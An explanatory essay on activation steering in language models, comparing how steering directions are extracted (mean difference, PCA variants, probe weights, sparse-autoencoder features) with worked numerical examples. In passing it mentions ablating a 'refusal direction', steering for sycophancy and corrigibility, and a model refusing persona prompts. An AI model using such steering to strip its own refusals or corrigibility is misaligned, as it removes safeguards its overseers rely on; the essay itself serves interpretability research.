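# How steering results depend on the way directions are extracted from language models

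## What a steering direction is and how one is extracted

Representation engineering is a group of methods for reading and changing a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of retraining the network or rewording its prompt. With a language model, the first step is usually to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as honesty or politeness. The second step, called activation steering, is to push the activations along that direction, or remove the direction from them, while the model writes.

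Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and takes little computation. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did the computation needed to steer a model of 7 billion parameters in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Finetuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Steering also slows generation only a little. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built a steering library called EasySteer, lost about 12 percent of generation speed on short texts and 6 percent on long ones when they intervened at every layer of a small model.

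### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). The list it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. Every activation in a model has the same length, so we can treat each one as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In GPT-2-XL, this space has 1,600 dimensions.

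Most steering work relies on the description of these vectors in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes a new vector from the one it receives and adds the two together. The residual stream for each token is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added.

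Because each layer only adds to the total, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 16 stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the individual entries of the list have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's output. So there is no reason to expect entry 212 to stand for politeness. If politeness has a simple representation in the space, it is more likely to be a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of all the entries.

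### The linear representation hypothesis

The expectation that concepts lie along directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to word vectors. In 2013 researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction ran between male and female. The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. One widely used set of word vectors solved 75 percent of such analogies on an early test and under 30 percent on a larger one.

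The idea has some theoretical support. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model of how hidden concepts generate text, learning to predict the next token produces linear representations of those concepts. But as Lee and colleagues observe, such proofs cover only the last layer, while in experiments, the clearest directions and the most effective steering are in the middle of the network. Nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch between theory and experiment.

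The strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, is false. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. Their best example is a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off an activation) could distinguish black stones from white ones only 62 to 75 percent of the time. When researchers redefined the feature as "my stone or yours", accuracy at one of the middle layers rose to 99 percent.

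Even a perfect probe can't show that a model uses the concept it detects, because a model can carry information that plays no part in its output. Showing that the model uses the concept requires an intervention. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and treat "linear representation" as a family of claims. A direction can be a displacement, which one adds to an activation, or a measuring rule, which one multiplies by an activation to get a score. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they behave differently under a change of coordinates, and Yao and colleagues hold that the procedure that produced the list is part of the claim.

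### Politeness, from start to finish

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) used a set-up close to the simplest possible to steer Llama-3.1-8B for politeness and other traits.

Extraction starts with contrastive pairs, each made of two texts that ideally differ only in whether the concept is present. Venkatesh and Kurapath used 50 pairs per trait. A pair for politeness might be "Could you send me the file when you have a moment?" and "Send me the file." The polite sentence is longer, as most polite sentences are, so a direction computed from many such pairs would partly represent length. For this reason, *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a safety study of models given personalities, describes 200 pairs per trait matched for length, topic and sentence structure.

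Other researchers have the model write the texts. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) studied 53 traits, including impoliteness. They instructed the model to show a trait or to avoid it and collected the two sets of responses. This method can fail if the model refuses. When the instruction contained the word "evil", OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused to answer in character, so one of the two sets was empty.

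Next the researcher runs the model on every text and records activations at a chosen layer, from one or more tokens. Venkatesh and Kurapath used layer 16 of 32. In their formal description, the activation comes from the final token, a common choice because its activation can contain information from all the earlier tokens. Zeng and colleagues instead averaged the activations over all the tokens of the response.

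The simplest way to compute a direction from the recorded activations is the mean difference, which subtracts the average for the impolite texts from the average for the polite texts. Differences that vary randomly from pair to pair tend to cancel, leaving the consistent ones. The usual alternatives are principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, and the weights of a linear probe.

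The result has a length as well as a direction. Some papers keep the length. Others, such as *Persona Non Grata*, divide by it to get a vector of length one, written v̂. From here on, a steering direction is the unit-length vector v̂, and a steering vector v is a direction together with a length.

Then comes the intervention. To strengthen the concept, one adds a multiple of the steering vector to the activation h while the model runs:

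h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering coefficient, and a negative value pushes towards impoliteness. To remove the concept, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here h·v̂ is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along v̂. The operation is called directional ablation. If an activation has only two entries, h = (3, 4), and the steering vector is v = (2, 0), then v̂ = (1, 0). Addition gives (5, 4) with α = 1 and (9, 4) with α = 3. Ablation gives (0, 4) regardless of the length of v.

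A steering vector's length affects the result when the vector is added to a model's activations, but not when its direction is ablated. Yao and colleagues noticed that a well-known study of refusal did both with the same mean-difference vector. The researchers added it at its natural length, normalised it before projecting it out, and reported both results as evidence for one refusal direction. Both operations are sound, but they test different things.

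The last step is to measure what the model writes. Venkatesh and Kurapath tried coefficients from 0 to 3 and had a ready-made text classifier score politeness between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues used coefficients from 0 to 2.5 and had a language model grade each response from 0 to 100. They called a trait steerable if it scored under 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points at full strength. Impoliteness met that standard in both their models. A careful experiment also includes a random-direction control, which applies the same intervention with a random vector of equal length to show what any disturbance of that size would do.

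### Four recipes from 2023

Four papers from 2023 supplied most of the procedures still in use. They agree on the outline above and on little else.

| Recipe | Texts | Where activations are read | Direction | How it is applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | One pair of short prompts | Residual stream, one layer | The difference itself | Added at a chosen position in the prompt |
| Inference-Time Intervention | Labelled true and false answers | Single attention heads, last token | Probe weights or mean difference | Added at selected heads for every new token |
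| Representation engineering | Typically 5 to 128 texts in a template | Last token by default | First principal component of differences | Added or projected out |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | Hundreds of two-option questions | Residual stream, at the answer letter | Mean difference | Added at all tokens after the prompt |

Activation Addition needs the least data, just one pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added it to the model's activations as it processed another prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued it with a declaration of love. When they added a vector made from the word "weddings" at the best layer, more than 90 percent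 of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 percent without it.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make answers more truthful by shifting the activations of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They trained a probe on each head of LLaMA-7B and shifted only the 48 heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones. They set the size of the shift in standard deviations of each head's activations. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the method raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The score counts only answers that are both true and informative.

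Zou and colleagues (2023) gave the field its name in *Representation Engineering*. They used a template to ask the model how much of a concept each text contains, so they didn't need labels, and took the first principal component of the differences between activations. They distinguished reading a concept from controlling it, and warned that a vector good for reading may be poor for control. For control, they found that running each new input under two opposed prompts and using the difference between the two runs worked better than a fixed vector.

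Panickssery and colleagues, usually cited in later papers as Rimsky et al., tried to fix Activation Addition, which they said worked for some behaviours but not others and depended too much on the prompt. They replaced its single pair of texts with hundreds of pairs. Each pair contained two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending in "A" and the other in "B", so the texts differed by a single token. The drawback of this format is that the activations always separate by letter as well as by behaviour.

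*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) still lists mean difference, principal components and probes as the widely used methods, and credits them to Rimsky, Zou and Li respectively. The credit to Li is a little misleading, because Li and colleagues tested probe weights, found that the mean difference worked better, and used that for their main results.

### When the recipe is part of the result

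That test shows how much steering results can depend on how the direction is extracted. It used the same model, benchmark and intervention method throughout, and tuned the strength separately for each direction. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 percent without steering, 31.2 with a random direction, 34.8 with the probe direction and 42.3 with the mean difference. Someone who had tried only the probe direction would have reported that steering for truthfulness barely works.

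Like the choice of estimator, the choice of token at which activations are read can greatly affect how well a direction steers. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B that varied only the token, keeping the texts and algorithm the same. Directions extracted at the marker that opens a message header steered the model towards a mood about 73 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for those extracted at the marker that closes the header.

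Steering results also depend on how the output is measured. When Panickssery and colleagues added their sycophancy vector to Llama 2 13B, the average probability of the sycophantic answer on multiple-choice questions fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. With their vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, the probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83. But when GPT-4 rated free-form answers, all seven behaviours, including sycophancy, changed as intended.

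The politeness direction also depends on the extraction method. Venkatesh and Kurapath used principal components to compute a second politeness vector for Llama from the same 50 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between this vector and the mean difference was 0.32, so the two methods gave rather different directions from the same data and model.

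A statement like "steering works for honesty" may therefore be a statement about one extraction recipe, the full set of choices behind a direction. Coefficients do not carry over either: an α of 15 counts standard deviations in Li and colleagues' method, while in Turner and colleagues' it would multiply the raw difference between two prompts. The choices that can change the result are these:

1. The estimator: mean difference, principal component or probe weights.
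2. Whether the direction comes from contrasted activations at all. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions without being told which concepts to look for, or from training a vector directly on the model's output.
3. The contrast data: which texts, how many, and what else differs between the two sides.
4. The layer and the token at which the activations are read.
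5. The strength, including the length of the vector that the coefficient multiplies.
6. Whether one adds the direction or removes it.

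## Mean difference, principal components and linear probes on the same data

Suppose a researcher has recorded activations for a set of polite texts and a set of impolite ones, all at the same layer and token. An estimator is the rule that turns these two sets of vectors into one direction. The usual estimators are the mean difference, principal component analysis (PCA) and the weights of a linear probe. These can give very different directions even with unlimited data, because they measure different properties of it. The name "PCA" covers at least five procedures, some of which don't use the difference between the two sets.

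### Two class means and a covariance

The polite texts have average activation μ+, the impolite texts have average activation μ−, and the difference between them is δ = μ+ − μ−. Texts within a class also differ in subject, length and vocabulary, and the within-class covariance matrix Σ describes the resulting variation in activations. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries show how strongly two coordinates vary together. To keep the formulas short, we assume that both classes have the same Σ and the same number of texts.

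An example with only two coordinates, x and y, is enough to show how the estimators come apart:

δ = (2, 0)

Σ = [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 4]]

Polite texts average 2 units higher in x than impolite texts, and the same in y. Within each class, x has a variance of 1, y has a variance of 4, and their correlation is 0.75. For example, y might mostly track the length of the text. Polite and impolite texts would then be equally long on average, but longer texts of either kind would tend to be higher in both y and x. On a graph, the two classes are identical tilted ellipses, with the polite one to the right.

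The mean difference is δ, which points along the x-axis, at an angle of 0°, and doesn't depend on Σ. Computing it doesn't require paired texts, because the average of the pair differences equals the difference of the averages no matter how the texts are paired.

To compare directions as detectors, one can use discriminability, or d′. This is the gap between the class means along a direction, divided by the standard deviation within the classes along it. For a direction w,

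d′ = (w·δ) / √(wᵀΣw)

Along the mean difference, d′ is 2. If the classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped), a threshold halfway between the means classifies 84 percent of texts correctly.

### Why a probe tilts away from the mean difference

The direction with the highest d′ is the linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. In the example it is proportional to (8, −3), which lies at −21°. Its d′ is 3.02, and it classifies 93 percent of texts correctly.

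The best detector uses y, even though polite and impolite texts don't differ in y on average, because y helps to cancel noise in x. Dividing the discriminant by 8 gives the score x − 0.375y. When a text has a high x merely because it is long, it tends to have a high y as well, and the subtraction corrects for that. The standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.66, while the average gap between the classes stays at 2 because y contributes nothing to it.

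A logistic probe, the most common kind of linear probe, models the log-odds that a text is polite as w·h plus a constant. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the true log-odds have exactly this form, with w = Σ⁻¹δ, so the fitted weights converge to the same discriminant as the number of texts grows.

Researchers used classifier weights to represent concepts well before anyone steered language models with them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) defined the vector for a concept such as "striped" as the normal to a boundary in activation space that separates examples of the concept from other examples. The normal is perpendicular to the boundary and generally differs from the direction between the class averages. Adding δ to the impolite average gives the polite average. Moving the same distance along the discriminant instead raises x by 1.87 and lowers y by 0.70,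 which puts y below the average of either class. If y tracks length, this pushes the model towards short texts as well as politeness, although polite texts are no shorter than impolite ones.

### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists had already run into this problem with brain recordings. They would train a classifier to distinguish two mental states and then assume that the channels with large weights were the ones involved. This is a mistake, and a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explained why. In its simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1). The two weights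 are equally large, though the second channel contains none of the brain signal.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish an activation pattern from an extraction filter. The pattern, a, describes how a signal s appears in the data, h = as + noise. The filter, w, is used to estimate the signal from the data, ŝ = w·h. With two classes, the pattern is the mean difference. The filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, so one can't tell from a weight which purpose it serves. Yao and colleagues make a similar distinction between a displacement and a measuring rule.

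One can convert a filter into a pattern. If W is a matrix with the filters as its columns, Σ_h is the covariance of all the data and Σ_ŝ is the covariance of the estimated signals, then the patterns are the columns of

A = Σ_h W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

The result assumes that the remaining noise is uncorrelated with the estimated signals. For a single signal, it reduces to a ∝ Σ_h w, so multiplying the filter w by the covariance Σ_h gives a up to scale.

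Applying this formula to the discriminant gives the direction of the mean difference, δ. With the within-class covariance Σ, the result is δ itself, since ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ. The formula actually uses the covariance of all the data, which for two equal classes is Σ + ¼δδᵀ, where δδᵀ is the matrix of products of δ's entries. The extra term is the variance added by the gap between the classes. The product is then (1 + d′²/4)δ, where d′ is the discriminant's d′. This vector is longer than δ but has the same direction. In the example, multiplying (8, −3) by [[2, 1.5], [1.5, 4]] gives (11.5, 0).

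A discriminant can point far from the mean difference and still detect the class only slightly better. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel carries information about the class. The discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), which puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel and tilts it 63° from the mean difference. Its score has a correlation of 0.92 with the true class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

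If the noise were uncorrelated and equally large in every direction, the discriminant would point in the same direction as the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues say that the channels in real brain data are hardly ever uncorrelated.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applied the same idea to concepts in neural networks. It fits each coordinate of the activation as a linear function of the concept label and uses the slopes as the vector. When the label is yes or no, the vector is the difference between the class means. Corrections for noise shift the direction of classifier weights but not of this vector.

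Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) state in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the mean difference estimates the direction along which activations change with a concept, provided that this direction is fixed and other factors are controlled. In an experiment with an image classifier, they controlled the other factors by pasting the same 64 birds onto both land and water backgrounds. They used the resulting background direction to train the classifier not to rely on the background, and the mean difference worked better than the probes they tried. This result supports the general argument, but it comes from training a vision model and doesn't show how steering a language model would turn out.

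There is also an argument for steering with the filter. The later layers of a model process activations largely by taking dot products, as a probe does. If a later layer computed a politeness score with weights equal to the discriminant, adding the discriminant would change that score more than adding any other vector of the same length. The mean difference would produce 94 percent of that change in the two-dimensional example, but only 45 percent with the 63° tilt in Haufe and colleagues' example.

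Only experiments can show whether later layers cancel noise in this way. Li and colleagues found that the mean difference worked better than probe weights on TruthfulQA, which is evidence against the idea for that model and task.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, find it surprising that a detection direction can steer at all. They steered models from English into Chinese with directions learned by telling the two languages apart, a trivial task that gave no reason to expect the directions to translate. They illustrate the problem with two long, thin classes lying side by side. A straight shift carries one class onto the other, but it runs mostly along their length, so the classes overlap heavily when projected onto it. The best direction for detection runs across them. In the terms used here, the shift is δ, which has a low d′, and the best detection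 direction is Σ⁻¹δ, which has a high one.

### Probes trained on few texts

The formula Σ⁻¹δ describes a probe trained on more data than most steering experiments provide. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and Venkatesh and Kurapath had 50 pairs of texts for each trait. A covariance matrix estimated from 100 texts has zero variance in most directions, so it has no inverse. With so few texts, a logistic probe can usually separate the training data perfectly along many directions, and the details of its training determine which one it learns.

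Stopping the training early pulls the probe towards the mean difference. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, work out the first step of training for a probe whose weights start at zero. At that point the probe assigns every text a probability of one half, so all texts count equally. With N pairs and a learning rate of η, the weights after one step are

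w = (η/4N)(Σᵢ h+ᵢ − Σᵢ h−ᵢ)

where Σᵢ means the sum over pairs. This vector has exactly the direction of the mean difference, and only the later steps turn it away. (In their own experiments, Im and Li trained for 1,000 steps.)

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, has a similar effect. A standard regularised version of the linear discriminant adds a number λ to every diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it. In the two-dimensional example, the direction is at −21° with λ = 0, −17° with λ = 1 and −6° with λ = 10. A researcher who reports only "the probe direction" could mean any of these.

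The intercept, the constant that a classifier adds to w·h, also affects the direction. Beaglehole and colleagues left it out of all their methods when extracting directions because including it made steering worse. Without an intercept, the boundary between the classes must pass through the origin, so the direction depends on where the activations lie as well as on how they vary. For example, if a probe fits labels of +1 and −1 by least squares and the midpoint between the two class means is at (0, 3), its direction is −21° with an intercept, the same as the discriminant, and −7° without one.

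Beaglehole and colleagues' main method trains a nonlinear classifier as the probe and computes its gradient at each training text, which is the direction in which a small step would change the prediction fastest. It then takes the principal direction of these gradients. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere, so the method would return w. The method is best understood as a generalised filter. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with this direction, the weights of a logistic probe and the mean difference, after scaling each to length one.

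### Five procedures called PCA

PCA takes a set of vectors, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which the centered vectors vary most. This direction is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and it depends entirely on which vectors one supplies.

The most obvious option is to pool the activations of both classes, which Im and Li test as "PCA of embeddings". The covariance of the pooled data is Σ + ¼δδᵀ, and in the example its top eigenvector is at 62°. The gap between polite and impolite texts raises the variance of x by only 1, to 2, while the variance of y is 4, so the direction mostly reflects y, which has nothing to do with politeness. The direction would be closer to the x-axis than to the y-axis only if the gap grew from 2 to more than about 3.5.

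Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) apply PCA to the positive examples alone in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering and detection methods. They subtract the mean of the positive activations and take the direction of greatest remaining variance. The relevant matrix is then just Σ, and the direction in the example is 67.5°. Doubling the gap between the classes or moving the impolite texts elsewhere would not change it. Such a direction can still capture the concept if the activations vary mainly in how strongly they express it. This is conceivable in their setting because they use activations from every token, and some tokens in a polite reply express politeness more than others.

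They also implement linear artificial tomography (LAT), which they credit to Zou and colleagues. LAT shuffles all the activations, splits them into random pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, divides each difference by its length, and applies PCA. With two equal classes, about half of the pairs come from a single class and contain no contrast between polite and impolite. Without the division by length, the matrix is 2Σ + ½δδᵀ, twice the pooled covariance, so the direction is again 62°. Dividing by length keeps a few very large differences from dominating the result.

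Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between using only positive examples and using all examples, for either PCA or LAT. With only positive examples, LAT never compares the two classes. The contrast between the classes apparently contributed little to either method's performance on their data.

The remaining procedures use contrastive pairs. Im and Li describe the method of Zou and colleagues as PCA on the differences h+ − h−. Standard PCA first subtracts the average difference δ, which is the shift that steering is supposed to reproduce, leaving only the variation around δ. Im and Li point out that in the ideal case, where every pair differs by the same vector v*, the differences don't vary, so PCA can't identify a direction, even though v* is a perfect steering vector and the mean difference equals it exactly.

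Beaglehole and colleagues avoid this problem with a small change to their PCA baseline. Before applying PCA, they multiply each difference at random by +1 or −1. Half the differences now run from impolite to polite and half from polite to impolite, so their average is close to zero, and subtracting it removes almost nothing. If d stands for a pair's difference, flipping its sign leaves the product ddᵀ unchanged, and PCA therefore works on

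E[ddᵀ] = Cov(d) + δδᵀ

where E denotes an average over pairs and Cov(d) is the covariance of the differences. In Im and Li's ideal case, all the vectors are now either v* or −v*, and PCA returns the direction of v*. So a random sign that looks like a technicality decides whether the shift between the classes enters the calculation.

This is what all the estimators give for the two-dimensional example:

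| Estimator | Matrix that PCA works on | Angle | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | – | 0° | 2.00 |
| Linear discriminant | – | −21° | 3.02 |
| PCA, both classes pooled | Σ + ¼δδᵀ | 62° | 0.44 |
| LAT, without division by length | 2Σ + ½δδᵀ | 62° | 0.44 |
| PCA, positive examples only | Σ | 67.5° | 0.36 |
| PCA, centred differences | 2Σ or 0.2Σ | 67.5° | 0.36 |
| PCA, sign-flipped differences, unrelated pairs | 2Σ + δδᵀ | 54° | 0.56 |
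| PCA, sign-flipped differences, well-matched pairs | 0.2Σ + δδᵀ | 5° | 1.76 |

A direction with a d′ of 0.36 would classify 57 percent of texts correctly, where guessing would get 50.

### Why good pairs rescue PCA

The largest change in the table comes from how the texts are paired. With sign-flipped differences, PCA gives 54° when the pairs are unrelated and 5° when they are well matched, even though each group of texts, polite and impolite, has the same statistics in both cases.

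If a random polite text is paired with a random impolite one, their individual variation is independent and the variances add, so Cov(d) = 2Σ. If the two texts share a topic, length and structure, subtracting one from the other cancels most of that variation. When the variation has correlation ρ between the two texts, Cov(d) = 2(1 − ρ)Σ. The well-matched pairs in the table have ρ = 0.9, which leaves 0.2Σ, so the shift δ dominates. At ρ = 0.5 the direction is 36°.

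The mean difference and the discriminant don't depend on the pairing, except through sampling error. With 50 unrelated pairs, the y-coordinate of the estimated mean difference has a standard error of 0.4, enough to turn the direction by about 11°. With 50 well-matched pairs, the standard error is 0.13, which turns the direction by less than 4°. So careful pairing makes the estimate of the mean difference more precise, but it changes what sign-flipped PCA estimates.

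For this reason, one dataset can't establish how the estimators compare in general. Sign-flipped PCA and the mean difference may give nearly the same direction when the texts are two copies of a question with different answers, but very different directions when the texts are only loosely related. Venkatesh and Kurapath's two politeness vectors for Llama were about 71° apart. Even without an error in either computation, an angle that large can arise when the texts vary more in some other respect than in politeness and the PCA variant gives too little weight to the shift in politeness.

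The sign of a PCA direction is also arbitrary. If a direction has the greatest variance, so does its opposite, and software may return either. With the wrong sign, a vector meant to steer toward politeness steers toward rudeness. Hsu and colleagues orient each direction so that the projections of the activations onto it correlate positively with the labels. Beaglehole and colleagues use the same rule for the directions from their nonlinear classifier. This works well when the direction separates the classes clearly. For the direction at 67.5°, with ten labelled texts per class, comparing the average projections would give the wrong sign about one time in five.

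The length of the mean difference is the distance between the class means. A principal component has length one by convention, so its length is not meaningful, and the length of a probe's weight vector depends on how the probe was trained. Wu and colleagues rescale all three to length one, which makes the directions comparable but discards the distance between the class means.

### Im and Li's theorem

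Im and Li also give a formal argument for the mean difference, and it doesn't require the classes to be Gaussian or to have the same covariance. Take pairs of activations h+ and h−, add one fixed vector v to every h−, and measure how far each result lies from its partner. The average squared distance is

L(v) = E‖h+ − h− − v‖²

They prove that the mean difference, v = E(h+ − h−), minimizes L. The derivative of L with respect to v is 2v − 2E(h+ − h−), which is zero only when v is the mean difference. Since L is convex, this point is the minimum.

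One can also split L into two parts:

L(v) = E‖h+ − h− − δ‖² + ‖v − δ‖²

The first term depends on the pairs, and no fixed vector can change it. The second term is the squared distance between the chosen vector and the mean difference. For unrelated pairs in the two-dimensional example, L is 14 without steering and 10 with the mean difference. The discriminant, scaled to the same length, gives 10.5, which is nearly as good by this measure. The pooled PCA direction gives 14.2, slightly worse than no steering. For well-matched pairs, the mean difference lowers L from 5 to 1.

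The theorem is correct, but it concerns the closeness of activations. L has no term for the model's output or for the layers after the intervention, so the theorem would hold even for a layer whose activations had no effect on politeness.

Adding the mean difference δ to the impolite activations makes their average score equal that of the polite activations for any linear score u·h, whatever the weights u. A vector along the discriminant or a principal component can't guarantee this for every u. If the later layers were linear, adding δ would therefore make everything they compute match the polite texts on average. But the real layers are nonlinear, so two sets of activations with the same average can lead to quite different text.

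The usual practice of tuning the steering coefficient is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. By the measure L, the best coefficient for the mean difference is always 1, since any other value moves v away from δ. If L were a reliable proxy for behaviour, the mean difference would need no tuning. Yet in their multiple-choice tests, where the mean difference did best on most behaviours, Im and Li used validation questions to choose each method's multiplier from six values between 0.5 and 3.

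The theorem also does not distinguish the concept from any other difference between the two sets of texts. If the mean difference partly reflects text length, it is still the vector that minimises L.

The theorem is also about moving negative examples to positive ones. Steering usually adds the vector to every input, including those where the model would already behave as desired. An impolite activation at μ− moves to μ+, as intended, but a polite one at μ+ moves to μ+ + δ, outside the range expected from either set of texts. Im and Li note that their objective ignores such cases. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the desired answer, they found that adding the mean difference made that answer less likely.

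## Sparse features and directions trained on the model's output

Researchers compute a mean difference, a principal component or a probe from texts they have collected to express a concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled text first, and researchers then search these for one that matches the concept. Other methods directly train a vector by gradient descent until adding it makes the model write the desired text.

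### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that turns one activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each entry of z belongs to one feature and measures how active that feature is. The function σ sets weak entries to zero. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, σ keeps an entry only if it reaches a learned threshold. Activations in Gemma-2-9B have 3,584 entries, while the SAEs in the experiments below have about 16,000 or 131,000 features.

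Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the training loss for Gemma Scope as

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features. The loss is low when the SAE rebuilds the activation accurately from few features. Many other SAEs penalise the sum of the entries of z instead of their number. Neither version refers to any particular concept or to what the model writes, so a concept that is rare in the training text may never get a feature of its own.

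Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector d_f, which the SAE multiplies by the feature's activity and adds to the reconstruction. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the encoder vector is a filter and the decoder vector is a pattern. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Haufe and colleagues as their reason for steering with the decoder vector.

For example, suppose that politeness has the decoder vector (1, 0) and formality has (0.6, 0.8). To detect politeness without responding to formality, the encoder vector has to be perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), such as (1, −0.75). Adding that encoder vector to an activation would add 1.56 units of politeness and remove 0.94 units of formality, while adding the decoder vector would change only politeness.

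One can add the decoder vector like any other steering vector, or one can clamp the feature, which means holding its activity at a fixed value α. To clamp a feature, one encodes the activation, replaces z_f with α, decodes the result, and adds back the reconstruction error h − ĥ. Everything except the change in z_f cancels, leaving

h ← h + (α − z_f)d_f

Clamping is therefore addition with a coefficient that varies from token to token. It adds αd_f where the feature is inactive and weakens the feature where its activation already exceeds α.

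Wu and colleagues added decoder vectors in the main AxBench tests and tried clamping as a variation. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, clamping averaged 0.088 and addition 0.165. They also noticed that clamping to low values changed the model's output much as clamping to high values did. Their published formula may explain this, because z_f is the raw product of encoder vector and activation, without the bias or the threshold. This product can be far from zero when a feature is inactive. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B with a bias of 86, which offsets strongly negative products on ordinary text. If Wu and colleagues' code follows their formula, clamping such a feature to zero would push the activation far along d_f.

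### Choosing a feature by its label or by detection

With a trained SAE, the main choice is which feature to use. The simplest way to find one is to search the automatic labels. Neuronpedia, a public website, has labels for the Gemma Scope features. Language models wrote these labels, mostly from the texts that activate each feature.

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from these labels and steered towards each concept with the feature that carried the label. A feature with a wrong label therefore fails the test even if it steers well towards something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor results.

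They also used 144 labelled texts per concept to choose the feature whose activity best separated texts with the concept from those without it. Detection improved greatly, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that responds reliably to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure these two properties separately. They first apply the logit lens to each feature's decoder vector. This multiplies the vector by the model's output matrix and gives a list of 20 tokens that the vector promotes.

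- The input score is the fraction of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on its list.
- The output score measures how much the feature promotes the tokens on its list. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers strongly amplify the feature. They take the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, reduce it according to the token's rank, and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model.

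They computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

A feature for the word "primary" at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately did nothing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model continue "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

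To test whether the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in 20 tokens of steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Discarding features at random didn't raise the average. One would expect the output score and this count to agree, because they use the same list of tokens. The test does check whether a feature that promotes a token at one position also does so over the next 20.

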